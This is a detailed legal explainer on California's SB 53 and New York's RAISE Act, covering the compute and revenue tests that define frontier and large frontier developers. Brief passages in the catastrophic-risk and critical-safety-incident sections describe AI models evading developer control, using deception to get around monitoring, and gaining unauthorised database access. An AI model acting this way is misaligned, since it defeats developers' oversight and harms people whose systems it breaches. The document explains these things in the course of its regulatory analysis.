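# Frontier developers and large frontier developers in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

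## What the two laws regulate and why they have two tiers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act regulate the companies that train the most compute-intensive AI models. Each law places a few duties on all of these companies and many more on those with over $500 million in annual revenue.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December (the law firm Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). On 27 March 2026 she signed a chapter amendment, a bill that changes a newly signed law on terms the governor and legislature agreed at signing. The amendment replaced the original provisions with new ones that closely track California's,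 according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

States are regulating frontier AI because Congress has not. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025) presented the law as filling a gap left by the federal government. A year after signing it, Newsom was still calling for national rules.

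### Foundation models and training compute

Both laws concern foundation models, meaning AI models that have broad training data, a general-purpose design and the flexibility to handle many different tasks. The large language models behind chatbots are the familiar example. A program that only forecasts hurricane tracks is not a foundation model, however much computing went into it.

Training a model means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. This takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, and the total number of operations is the model's training compute. Under both laws, a frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A machine performing a billion billion operations every second would need a little over three years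 to complete 10^26.

SB 53 applies to the developer of the underlying model, regardless of how its customers use the model. Other AI laws apply based on what a system does. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) contrasts SB 53 with the Colorado AI Act, which covers "high-risk" systems and applies to the businesses that use them as well as those that build them.

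### Disclosure instead of licensing

Both laws require the companies they cover to publish information about their models and report certain events to the state. The larger companies must also publish a frontier AI framework, a document that sets out how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. They must then follow it, and the state can enforce it. Neither law requires an official to approve a model before release or sets a level of danger at which a company has to stop. The larger companies set their own thresholds in their frameworks.

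The approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by an expert group that Newsom convened, which based its principles on "trust but verify". In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Singer, Ziosi and colleagues explain that lawmakers who act before they have good evidence may entrench rules that do not work, while those who wait for it may leave the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later laws, and it leaves the design of safety practices to the companies, which hold much of the technical expertise. This account is sympathetic, since Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, contributed to both reports. But John Bailey reaches a similar view in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. He considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology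 that changes faster than detailed rules can.

New York comes closer to licensing in one respect. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a company in the upper tier may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the cost of administering the law. The items the statute lists are the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact people. None concerns the safety of a model, so this is a registration, not a safety licence.

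An earlier bill and a later law went further. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to take steps against others' misuse of their models and imposed larger penalties. Illinois followed with its own law on 6 July 2026. It requires an independent audit of a developer's safety practices, which no other US jurisdiction did (Dunne, 2026, *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*).

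California and New York may go beyond disclosure. On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a framework for outside organisations to assess AI systems. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes the framework as voluntary. Nine days later Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations, according to Kuang's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). A proposed second RAISE Act in New York would require independent audits and, according to StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026), could limit the computing resources that AI companies use.

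### Catastrophic risk

The risk that companies must assess and report on is a narrow one. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or deployment of one, will materially contribute to either of two outcomes. One is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and the other is more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from a single incident, and in that incident the model must be doing at least one of these things:

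- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

New York's wording, in the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026), is the same in substance.

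Both laws exclude some risks. A developer need not count the risk from information that is publicly accessible in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. The laws also exempt lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a frontier model in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in share prices after an AI accident would not count towards the $1 billion threshold, because lost share value is not a loss of property under either law.

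The definition excludes many serious harms because every element has to be present. If a model gave bad medical advice in thousands of separate conversations, it might injure far more than 50 people without any single incident reaching that number. If a bridge collapsed with 60 people on it because an engineer had relied on a model's faulty calculations, that single incident would be above the threshold, but the model would have done none of the three things on the list. Job losses and discrimination are also outside the definition, and other laws have to deal with them.

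### Critical safety incidents

Catastrophic risk is about what might happen. For events that have already happened the statutes use another term, critical safety incident, and a frontier developer of any size must report one to the state. There are four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
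- the developer or user loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The threshold for a critical safety incident varies a lot across this list. A theft of weights or a loss of control is reportable only if it injures at least one person, so copying the weights of even the world's most capable model would not qualify by itself. Deception is reportable even if nobody is hurt, unless it occurs in an evaluation that the developer designed to provoke it.

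Singer, Ziosi and colleagues point out that models have exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Under the statutory wording, a break-in of that kind that injured nobody would be reportable only if the model also deceived its developer in the way described, or if the damage reached catastrophic scale.

SB 53's whistleblower chapter defines both terms more broadly than the rest of the act does. Its definitions cover any foundation model, with no compute threshold, and a theft of weights that leads only to property damage also counts as a critical safety incident. The chapter can therefore protect an employee who handles such risks at a frontier developer and discloses a danger from a smaller model, even if the company has no duty to report it. New York's act has no whistleblower chapter.

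### Who administers the laws

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025; amendment 27 March 2026 |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Receives incident reports and risk summaries | Office of Emergency Services | An office within the Department of Financial Services |
| Sues for civil penalties | Attorney General | Attorney General |
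| Recommends changes to the law | Department of Technology, every year, starting by 1 January 2027 | The same office, every year from 1 January 2028 |
| Makes rules | Office of Emergency Services, only to accept federal incident-reporting standards as a substitute | The same office, with general power to implement the act |

Reports under SB 53 go to California's disaster agency, and those under the RAISE Act go to New York's regulator of banks and insurers. The agencies also differ in their power to make rules, which is probably the more important difference. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the New York department's rule-making and enforcement authority as broad, and the act's text supports this. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the office may consider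 further reporting or publication requirements if it decides they would help safety and transparency. Adding such a requirement to SB 53 would take another act of the California legislature.

New York's law is also expressly limited to frontier models that are developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. It exempts accredited New York colleges and universities to the extent that they do academic research on AI, and it exempts Empire AI, a research computing consortium.

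### Two tests, two tiers

Both statutes sort companies by a compute test and a revenue test, which are worded the same in each state. Under the compute test, a person that has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer. Under the revenue test, a frontier developer is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Its affiliates are the companies that control it, that it controls, or that share a controller with it.

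| | Revenue of $500 million or less | Revenue above $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| **More than 10^26 operations** | Frontier developer (lower tier) | Large frontier developer (upper tier) |
| **10^26 operations or fewer** | Outside both laws | Outside both laws |

Every cell in the bottom row is the same because the revenue test applies only to a company that is already a frontier developer. A retailer with $50 billion in sales that buys access to someone else's model has no duties under either law. A start-up with no revenue becomes a frontier developer once it begins a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations. It then has the lighter set of duties. According to Latham & Watkins, most of SB 53's obligations apply only to the upper tier.

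The California Legislature explained in SB 53's opening findings that it wanted a law that would follow the frontier of AI research and alert the public to serious risks from the most advanced systems, "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It added that the smaller companies' models, too, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

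The phrase about smaller companies combines size and distance from the frontier. The compute test already excludes companies behind the frontier, but the finding does not mention small companies at the frontier. SB 53 covers those companies but spares them most of the work. Elsewhere in the act, the Legislature directs the Department of Technology to consider whether the upper-tier definition still fits "well-resourced frontier developers", which suggests that revenue is used as a proxy for the ability to carry out the duties. Revenue is a poor proxy for danger, since two companies could train equally capable models with the same compute and fall into different tiers because one sells more.

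The extra duties also partly matched what the biggest companies were already doing. According to another finding, the major developers already published frontier AI frameworks voluntarily, but not all developers reported consistently or in enough detail.

New York's legislature adopted most of these findings when it amended the RAISE Act, including one on the benefits of AI for "wildfire forecasting and prevention". It left out both findings on smaller companies, so the New York act has California's two tiers without a stated reason for them.

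## The compute test: more than 10^26 operations

The compute test determines which companies are frontier developers. Both laws define a frontier developer as a person "who has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power on it to exceed 10^26 operations.

### The wording

The words "has trained" have no time limit. A company that once trained a model with more than 10^26 operations is still a frontier developer, even if it has built only small models since. JD Supra's compliance guide *California SB 53* likewise concludes that a company keeps its duties for the model that made it qualify, even if its later compute use drops below the threshold.

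The definition includes companies that have "initiated the training of" a frontier model, so a company that plans to use more than 10^26 operations qualifies on the first day of the run. If it plans 9 × 10^25 operations and the run grows, it becomes a frontier developer when it decides to exceed 10^26, or at the latest when it does so. Davis Wright Tremaine therefore advises companies to check both how much compute their training has used and how much they intend it to use.

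The status of a company that plans to exceed 10^26 operations but stops training at 3 × 10^25 is less clear. "Intends" is in the present tense, so the company may stop being a frontier developer when it abandons the plan. But it did initiate the training, which could mean that it remains one. The answer matters little for a company in the lower tier, because its main duty is to publish a transparency report when it deploys a frontier model, and this model never became one.

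The two states differ slightly on who counts as a "person". The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) defines the word to include a "group of persons acting in concert", so two unrelated companies that each carried out half of a training run could together be a single frontier developer. SB 53 does not define the word, so in California each company could argue that it had used only half the compute and was below the threshold.

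"Integer or floating-point" refers to the two ways computers store numbers. Chips run faster when they store each number in fewer bits, and developers increasingly train models that way, but both laws count an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one. The European Commission (2025) adopted the same rule in its guidelines on the EU's AI Act, which has a compute threshold of 10^25 operations. Those guidelines are not binding in California or New York, but they contain answers to many counting questions that the two statutes leave open.

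The count is cumulative. It includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. (Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts its weights according to how well it did.) Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* also describes the threshold as cumulative. Without this rule, a developer could stay under the threshold by stopping a run just short of 10^26 operations and counting any further training separately.

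### Estimating the count

Nobody has to tally operations one by one. For a large language model a standard approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters (roughly, the weights) and D is the number of tokens in the training data, a token being a word or part of a word. The 6 comes from the two halves of each training step. Running a token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working backward to find out how each parameter should change takes about four more.

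The European Commission gives this formula for dense models, which use every parameter on every token. Many newer models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters on each token. For these models, N is the number of active parameters.

A model with 400 billion active parameters reaches the line at about 42 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4.2 × 10^13) ≈ 1.01 × 10^26

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2024, has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

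6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

That is about a thirtieth of the threshold. Mistakenly using DeepSeek-V3's total of 671 billion parameters in the formula would give an answer 18 times too high, though still below 10^26.

The formula works less well for reinforcement learning, in which the model also has to generate text. Generating a token takes only the forward pass, about two operations per parameter. Suppose a developer has its model write 100 answers of equal length and trains it on the best ten. Per parameter and per token of answer length, generation takes 200 operations and training takes 60. A developer that counted only the training would report 60 of the 260 operations, less than a quarter.

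The European Commission counts the compute used to generate answers for training, including answers that are later discarded, unless the data is publicly accessible. SB 53 counts "computing for" reinforcement learning, which most naturally includes generation, since reinforcement learning cannot run without it. A developer could argue that only the operations that adjust the weights "train" a model. For a company near the threshold, the interpretation could determine whether the law applies.

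The Commission leaves out compute for testing a finished model, for failed experiments and for separate models that only score the answers. It also accepts any estimate accurate to within 30%. California and New York have no such list of exclusions and no margin of error, so a developer that estimates 9 × 10^25 operations has some reason to act as if it had exceeded 10^26.

### Time and money

The Commission's second formula calculates the same quantity from the hardware. It multiplies the number of chips by the time they run, their peak speed and their utilisation, which is the share of peak speed they achieve in practice. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, peaks at just under 10^15 16-bit operations per second. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s perform about 4 × 10^19 operations per second and need about 29 days, or 70 million chip-hours, to reach 10^26 operations.

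In mid-October 2026 an index of actual rentals put the H100 at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Exceeding 10^26 operations would cost about $192 million at the actual price and $248 million at the advertised price. Neither figure includes staff, data, or the experiments and failed runs that come before a successful run.

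Two prices from the same week differed by more than $50 million, which is a good reason to count operations instead of dollars. The original RAISE Act counted both, also requiring that compute costs exceed $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

### Modifying another company's model

Some developers publish their models' weights, and other companies then train these open models further on their own data. For example, a company might fine-tune a 400-billion-parameter open model, originally trained with more than 10^26 operations, on 100 million tokens. By the formula, the fine-tuning takes 2.4 × 10^20 operations, or about 170 H100 chip-hours, which would cost less than $500. Whether the company becomes a frontier developer depends on whether the original developer's operations count toward its total.

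*More on SB 53*, a newsletter essay written while the bill was pending, argues that companies that fine-tune others' models would have no duties under it. A frontier developer must have a model for which "the person has used, or intends to use" the required compute, and the essay takes "the person" to mean the developer alone. A company with more than $500 million in revenue could then stay out of the upper tier by licensing a base model and customising it, which the essay predicts will become the usual practice among large companies.

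A reader's comment below the essay argues the opposite. The counting rule includes "computing for the original training run" and does not require that the same company carried out that run. Since the definition of a frontier developer refers back to the counting rule, the original 10^26 operations would count toward the total of the company that spent $500, making it a frontier developer.

The essay's reading is more convincing. If a model's entire compute history counted against anyone who modified it, the words "the person has used" would have almost no effect. That reading would also fit poorly with the Legislature's stated aim of sparing smaller companies behind the frontier. Still, the counting rule is loosely drafted, and a court could adopt the comment's view. Davis Wright Tremaine says that companies that only use, license, host or build applications on others' models are not frontier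 developers, but it does not list fine-tuning.

The essay's reading leaves a gap. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and publishes it, and an unrelated company trains it further with another 2 × 10^25. The total is 1.1 × 10^26 operations, so the result is a frontier model. But neither company has used enough compute to be a frontier developer, so nobody would have to publish a transparency report for the model.

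SB 53 has no separate compute threshold for modifying an existing model, but other lawmakers have written one. The vetoed SB 1047 would have covered any model made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, according to a California Assembly analysis. In the EU, a company that modifies a model becomes responsible as its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, according to Freshfields.

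*More on SB 53* also raises the reverse problem, that the original developer could be responsible for changes made by strangers. The concern comes from the requirement that a frontier developer publish a transparency report when it deploys a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model. The essay proposed a sentence to rule out that responsibility, but the enacted law does not contain that sentence. The concern seems overstated, because a stranger's release is not a deployment by the original developer.

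### Successive runs and later training

The threshold applies to each model separately. A company that trains two unrelated models from scratch with 6 × 10^25 operations each has used 1.2 × 10^26 in all, but neither model exceeds the threshold. If it instead trains one model with 6 × 10^25 operations and then continues training it with another 6 × 10^25, the second run is a modification of the earlier model, so the operations are added together and the model exceeds the threshold.

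Operations are harder to count when a developer makes several models from one base model. A company might train a base model with 8 × 10^25 operations and then make three specialised versions, each with a further 10^25. Each version has had 9 × 10^25 operations of training, which suggests that none is a frontier model. On a very literal reading, however, "any" later fine-tuning that the developer applies to the base model counts, which brings the total to 1.1 × 10^26. The lower figure is more plausible because fine-tuning one version did not train the other two.

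A developer can also merge models by averaging their weights. For the EU's threshold, the Commission adds up the compute used for all the original models. SB 53 refers to modifications of "a preceding foundation model", in the singular, so a developer could argue that only one of the original models counts.

Reinforcement learning after a model's release can push a later version over the threshold. Suppose a company releases a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and three months later starts a round of reinforcement learning that will take 2 × 10^25 more. The company becomes a frontier developer when that round begins, and it must publish a transparency report when it deploys the resulting model. The original version stays below the threshold because the later operations did not train it.

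If the company had planned the reinforcement learning all along, the state could argue that it intended to pass 10^26 from the beginning and was a frontier developer throughout. The company could answer that it had finished one model and only later decided to build another from it. Neither statute specifies how firm an intention has to be. The timing would matter most to a company with more than $500 million in revenue, which needs a published framework as soon as it qualifies.

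### Distillation

Neither statute mentions distillation, which means training a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. Distillation can transfer much of the teacher's ability at a fraction of the cost.

On the most natural reading, the teacher's training compute does not count towards the student. The developer does not modify the teacher's weights, so the student is a new model, and its own training run is the original one. In the EU, the European Commission also expressly excludes compute used to train the parent model. The Commission does count the compute the teacher uses to write the training text if that text is not public, and one could argue that a student is "trained using" that computing power in California as well.

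Even the broader count may change little. Training a student model with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 1.8 × 10^24 operations. If a teacher model with 400 billion active parameters wrote all of that text, generating it took another 8 × 10^24 operations, which brings the total to about a tenth of the threshold.

A company that trained both the teacher and the student is a frontier developer anyway because of the teacher, and the only question is whether it owes a transparency report for the student. Another company that buys access to the teacher and distils it can end up with a very capable model and no duties under either law.

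### Compute at the time of use

Developers can also make a model more capable by letting it use more compute when someone runs it. For example, the model can write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or produce many answers and pick the best. This compute doesn't count toward the 10^26 threshold, because both laws count only the compute used to train the model.

A model with 100 billion active parameters performs about 2 × 10^17 operations when it writes a million tokens of reasoning for one task. After 500 million such tasks, it has performed about 10^26 operations. These would count toward the developer's total only if the developer saved the reasoning and trained a later model on it.

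*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) treats this as a serious weakness of compute thresholds generally. It summarises work by Pistillo and Villalobos, who identified four ways to build a highly capable model while staying under a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a small model into a bigger one, and using unusually large amounts of compute when the model is run. California's cumulative rule limits the first three when a company builds on its own earlier models. Whether it also limits them when the company builds on someone else's models depends on the disputed wording about modified models. The rule does not limit compute used when the model is run.

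Ansari suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in a single pass might take only 10^24 in one that computes for longer. These figures are illustrative, but if they are even roughly right, a developer could produce the same ability with a hundredth of the threshold compute. The model would then need the extra compute for every task.

A threshold based on compute at the time of use would be harder to apply in advance. A developer can estimate training compute before it starts, but it cannot know how heavily customers will use an unreleased model. Monitoring individual queries would also intrude on users' privacy far more than monitoring a training run does. Ansari concludes that training thresholds are still useful for a first screening of models but are not sufficient on their own.

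### Checking the figure from outside

Neither law requires a company to publish its training compute. The transparency report must cover items such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, but not the number of operations. A company that decides it is below the threshold files nothing, so there is no document to check. The California Legislature seems to have recognized this problem, since it told the Department of Technology to aim for definitions that people outside the company can verify. New York's office could probably require the figure under its power to add reporting requirements.

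For now, outsiders have to estimate the compute. If the weights are public, anyone can count the parameters, but the number of training tokens is known only if the developer discloses it. Outsiders can instead estimate from the size of the company's data centre and the length of the run. If a company ran 100,000 H100s for 29 days, the total would be about 7.5 × 10^25 operations at 30% utilisation and about 1.25 × 10^26 at 50%. An outsider who doesn't know the utilisation can therefore identify a company that is ten times over the threshold, but can't settle a close case.

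*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 technical mechanisms, finds that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on self-reported compute figures that they could not independently verify. Cloud providers' billing records are the most practical check available today. They show how many chips a customer used and for how long, and a provider could set an alert at some fraction of 70 million chip-hours without seeing the customer's data or code. But each provider sees only its own customers, so a developer could avoid the alert by splitting a run between several providers. It could also use its own data centre, where there are no billing records.

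Electricity use is harder to hide. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them can draw 70 megawatts, not counting cooling. At that rate, they would use more than 450 times as much electricity per day as training BLOOM, an earlier language model, did. But a power meter cannot distinguish training from climate simulation or other heavy computing, and Ansari found no published study of how often such monitoring would raise a false alarm. Software that classifies workloads from power, network and chip activity has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model when users cooperated. Researchers have not systematically tested it against developers who try to disguise their work.

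The most direct method would be a tamper-resistant counter on the chip. H100s already have counters that track operations, but Nvidia designed them for debugging and they are accessible through the chip's firmware, so they are weak evidence against a developer willing to cheat. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

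## The revenue test: $500 million, counted with affiliates

The revenue test decides which frontier developers are in the upper tier. A frontier developer qualifies if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in "annual gross revenues" in the previous calendar year.

Both laws define "affiliate" in terms of control, but neither defines control or "annual gross revenues". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, repeats the test without explaining these terms. So do Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, a page that invited public comment on the definitions. The companies in the examples below are invented.

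### Gross revenue

Gross revenue is everything a company earns before subtracting costs, including revenue unrelated to AI. If a shipping company with $8 billion in annual revenue starts a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations, it becomes a large frontier developer on the first day of the run, even if it has never sold an AI product.

*More on SB 53* cites a count of about 9,100 US companies with sales above $500 million in 2024, including banks, hospital systems and retailers. Any of them that trained a frontier model would be a large frontier developer from the start. The essay argues that this discourages them from building their own models, though it predicts that they would license one anyway. The effect is probably small, because a company that can spend $200 million on computing for one training run can also afford to write a safety framework.

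The test also counts revenue from outside the state. California's consumer privacy law has a $25 million threshold that uses the phrase "annual gross revenues", and businesses asked whether that meant worldwide revenue or only revenue from Californians. The California Attorney General's *FSOR Appendix A* answered that the law did not limit the threshold to revenue from Californians and that a regulation adding such a limit would be inconsistent with it. This answer doesn't bind a court interpreting SB 53, but the same reasoning applies because SB 53 has no geographic limit on revenue either. New York's act covers only models with some connection to the state, but that requirement doesn't limit which revenue counts.

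For companies near $500 million, the missing definition could decide which tier they fall into, because the same sales can be counted in more than one way. Suppose a lab sells access to its model through a cloud company's marketplace. Customers pay $550 million, and the cloud company keeps $110 million and passes $440 million to the lab. If the lab is the seller and the cloud company is its agent, the lab has $550 million in revenue and $110 million in costs. If the cloud company is the seller, the lab's revenue is $440 million. The word "gross" is a reason to use the higher figure, but it doesn't establish which company was the seller.

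Advance payments raise a similar problem. If a customer pays a lab $600 million up front for three years of service, ordinary accounting records $200 million of revenue each year. Counting cash as it arrives would put the lab in the upper tier on that payment alone.

California's education regulations, which use "annual gross revenue" to set a fee for schools, are more precise than SB 53. They require schools to calculate revenue under generally accepted accounting principles and exclude unearned tuition and refunds. A court would probably apply the same accounting principles to SB 53, because most large companies already use them.

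A foreign lab also has to convert its revenue into dollars. Revenue of €450 million is $495 million at an exchange rate of 1.10 and about $518 million at 1.15, and neither law specifies which rate to use.

### Run rate, valuation, funding and profit

News reports often give an AI company's annualised run rate, which is usually its latest month's revenue multiplied by 12. For a fast-growing company, this figure can be far higher than the revenue that counts under the laws.

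Suppose Tarnbrook, a lab with no affiliates, has already trained a frontier model. It earns $20 million in January 2026, and its monthly revenue rises by $10 million each month to reach $130 million in December. Its revenue for the year is $900 million. Its run rate, which is monthly revenue times 12, passes $500 million in April, when it reaches $600 million. Its actual revenue for the year doesn't pass $500 million until September. By December the run rate is $1.56 billion.

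Suppose that in the same year investors value Tarnbrook at $30 billion and buy $4 billion of new shares. Neither amount is revenue, because the valuation is an estimate of what the whole company is worth and the $4 billion is payment for part ownership of it. A start-up could therefore raise enough money to pay for the computing in more than a dozen frontier training runs and still be in the lower tier.

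The statutes don't settle whether donations count as "gross revenues". Nonprofits ordinarily record gifts as revenue, so a nonprofit lab that received $600 million from a donor could be in the upper tier even if it had no customers. The lab could argue that "gross revenues" means only income from business.

Profit does not affect whether a developer meets the test. If Tarnbrook spends $2.5 billion in 2026, it loses $1.6 billion but still enters the upper tier in 2027.

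### The preceding calendar year

A company's own revenue in one year determines its tier in the next. Tarnbrook earned $50 million in 2025, and the table tracks it through the $900 million year and two more years of uneven sales.

| Year | Revenue that decides the tier | Tier | Revenue earned during the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $50 million (2025) | Lower | $900 million |
| 2027 | $900 million (2026) | Upper | $450 million |
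| 2028 | $450 million (2027) | Lower | $700 million |
| 2029 | $700 million (2028) | Upper | not yet relevant |

Tarnbrook stays in the lower tier through 31 December 2026, although its revenue for the year passed $500 million in September. It is in the upper tier for all of 2027, even though its sales have halved. A company that grows very quickly can therefore spend most of a year above the $500 million threshold with only the lighter duties.

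The advantage of using the previous calendar year's revenue is that the total is fixed by 1 January, so a company with stable ownership can in principle know then whether it is above the line for the next 12 months. But a company that reaches $501 million on 30 December may not find out until its accountants close the books several weeks later, and it will have been in the upper tier since 1 January.

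California's privacy law was once less clear about timing. Businesses asked when its $25 million threshold began to apply to a growing company, and the California Attorney General replied that the office had not addressed the issue. *CA SB435*, a bill in the California Legislature to amend the privacy law, uses the preceding year's revenue "As of January 1 of the calendar year". SB 53 doesn't name a date, but the date is the same because the "preceding calendar year" changes only on 1 January.

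Many companies have fiscal years that don't end in December, so they have to recalculate their revenue for the calendar year. For example, a company with a fiscal year from July to June might have revenue of $210 million in the second half of 2025, $270 million in the first half of 2026 and $330 million in the second half of 2026. Its accounts for the fiscal year ending in June 2026 would show $480 million, but its revenue for calendar 2026 would be $600 million, putting it in the upper tier in 2027.

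A new company doesn't have to annualize revenue from a partial year. If it opens in September and earns $200 million by the end of December, its revenue for that calendar year is $200 million, not the $600 million it would have earned at that pace over 12 months.

A company just below $500 million could also delay some revenue. If it has earned $495 million by early December, it might postpone the start of a large contract until January. That would keep it in the lower tier for another year, but the postponed revenue would count toward the following year's test. Invoicing late for work already done wouldn't help under ordinary accounting, because the company has already earned the money.

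### No grace period

Neither law gives a company time to adjust after it enters the upper tier. On 1 January 2027, Tarnbrook must have a published frontier AI framework under SB 53. New York's law takes effect the same day and uses 2026 revenue, so Tarnbrook starts in its upper tier. If Tarnbrook develops, deploys or operates its model in New York, it must also have filed a disclosure statement with the New York office by then.

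In practice, Tarnbrook's warning period runs from September, when its revenue passes $500 million, to the end of the year. A company that crosses that threshold in late December has only a few days' warning.

The timing also affects what Tarnbrook must report about new models. If it releases a model on 20 December 2026, it must publish only the basic transparency report, but if it waits until 5 January 2027, the report must also summarise risk assessments made under its framework. To release on the January date, Tarnbrook would have to write the framework and do most of the assessment in 2026, before either law requires it to. Releasing in December avoids the longer report but not the framework, which must cover all of the company's frontier models from January.

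New York's office can make rules to implement the act and decides how companies file their statements, so it could ease the change for companies that have just become large, perhaps by setting a filing period. But the act prohibits a large frontier developer from operating without a current statement, and it's doubtful that a rule could suspend that prohibition. No California agency has comparable powers, so a company there that needed a few more weeks would depend on the Attorney General's decision not to sue.

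### Affiliates and control

Both laws add the revenue of a developer's affiliates to its own. Affiliates include the developer's parent company, its subsidiaries and its parent's other subsidiaries. Without this rule, a large company could stay in the lower tier by putting its AI work in a subsidiary that sold nothing.

The privacy law's rule on related companies is narrower than SB 53's. As restated in a bill (California Legislature, 2024), it covers a company that controls or is controlled by a covered business only if the two share branding and consumers' personal information. SB 53 has no such conditions, so a lab's total can include the revenue of an affiliated hotel chain that has a different name and does no AI work.

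All of an affiliate's revenue counts, even if the ownership is partial. If a company with $600 million in revenue owns 60% of a lab and controls it, the lab adds $600 million to its total, not $360 million. But the duties fall on the lab, and a parent that has never trained a frontier model doesn't become a frontier developer just because its subsidiary has trained one.

Sales between affiliates are harder to count. Suppose a lab has $250 million in sales to outside customers. Its sister company, a cloud provider, has $200 million in outside sales and charges the lab $300 million for computing. Adding the two companies' revenues gives $750 million, but outside customers paid only $450 million. Consolidated accounts, which treat a group as one business, would show the lower figure. The word "collectively" supports that approach, but neither law requires it.

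California and New York define an affiliate in nearly the same way as Rule 405 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In the SEC's *Definitions of terms* (2011), an affiliate is a person that controls, is controlled by, or is under common control with another, directly or through intermediaries. Rule 405 also defines control as the power to direct a person's management and policies, "whether through the ownership of voting securities, by contract, or otherwise". California and New York did not adopt this definition of control.

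A court could borrow the SEC's definition or the privacy law's. It could also use the definition in either of two federal rules from the Code of Federal Regulations: *Affiliate*, on arms exports, and *Control*, on foreign investment in US companies.

| Where the definition is used | What gives control | Role of percentages |
|---|---|---|
| Securities (Rule 405) | Power to direct management and policies, by votes, contract or otherwise | None |
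| California privacy law | A majority of votes, control over the election of most directors, or a controlling influence | More than 50% of any class of voting shares is enough, but not necessary |
| Arms exports | Ability to direct general policies or daily operations | Presumed at 25% of votes if nobody else controls as much |
| Foreign investment | Power that may come from a majority or "dominant minority" of votes, even if unused | No single figure |

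Rule 405 is the most likely choice because courts often assume that legislators who adopt familiar legal wording intend its usual meaning. This argument isn't conclusive, since the arms-export rule defines an affiliate in much the same words but adds a presumption that Rule 405 lacks. A California court might also prefer a definition from the state's own privacy law. The California Legislature directed courts to construe SB 53 liberally to achieve its purposes. That instruction, which New York's act lacks, favours a broad view of control.

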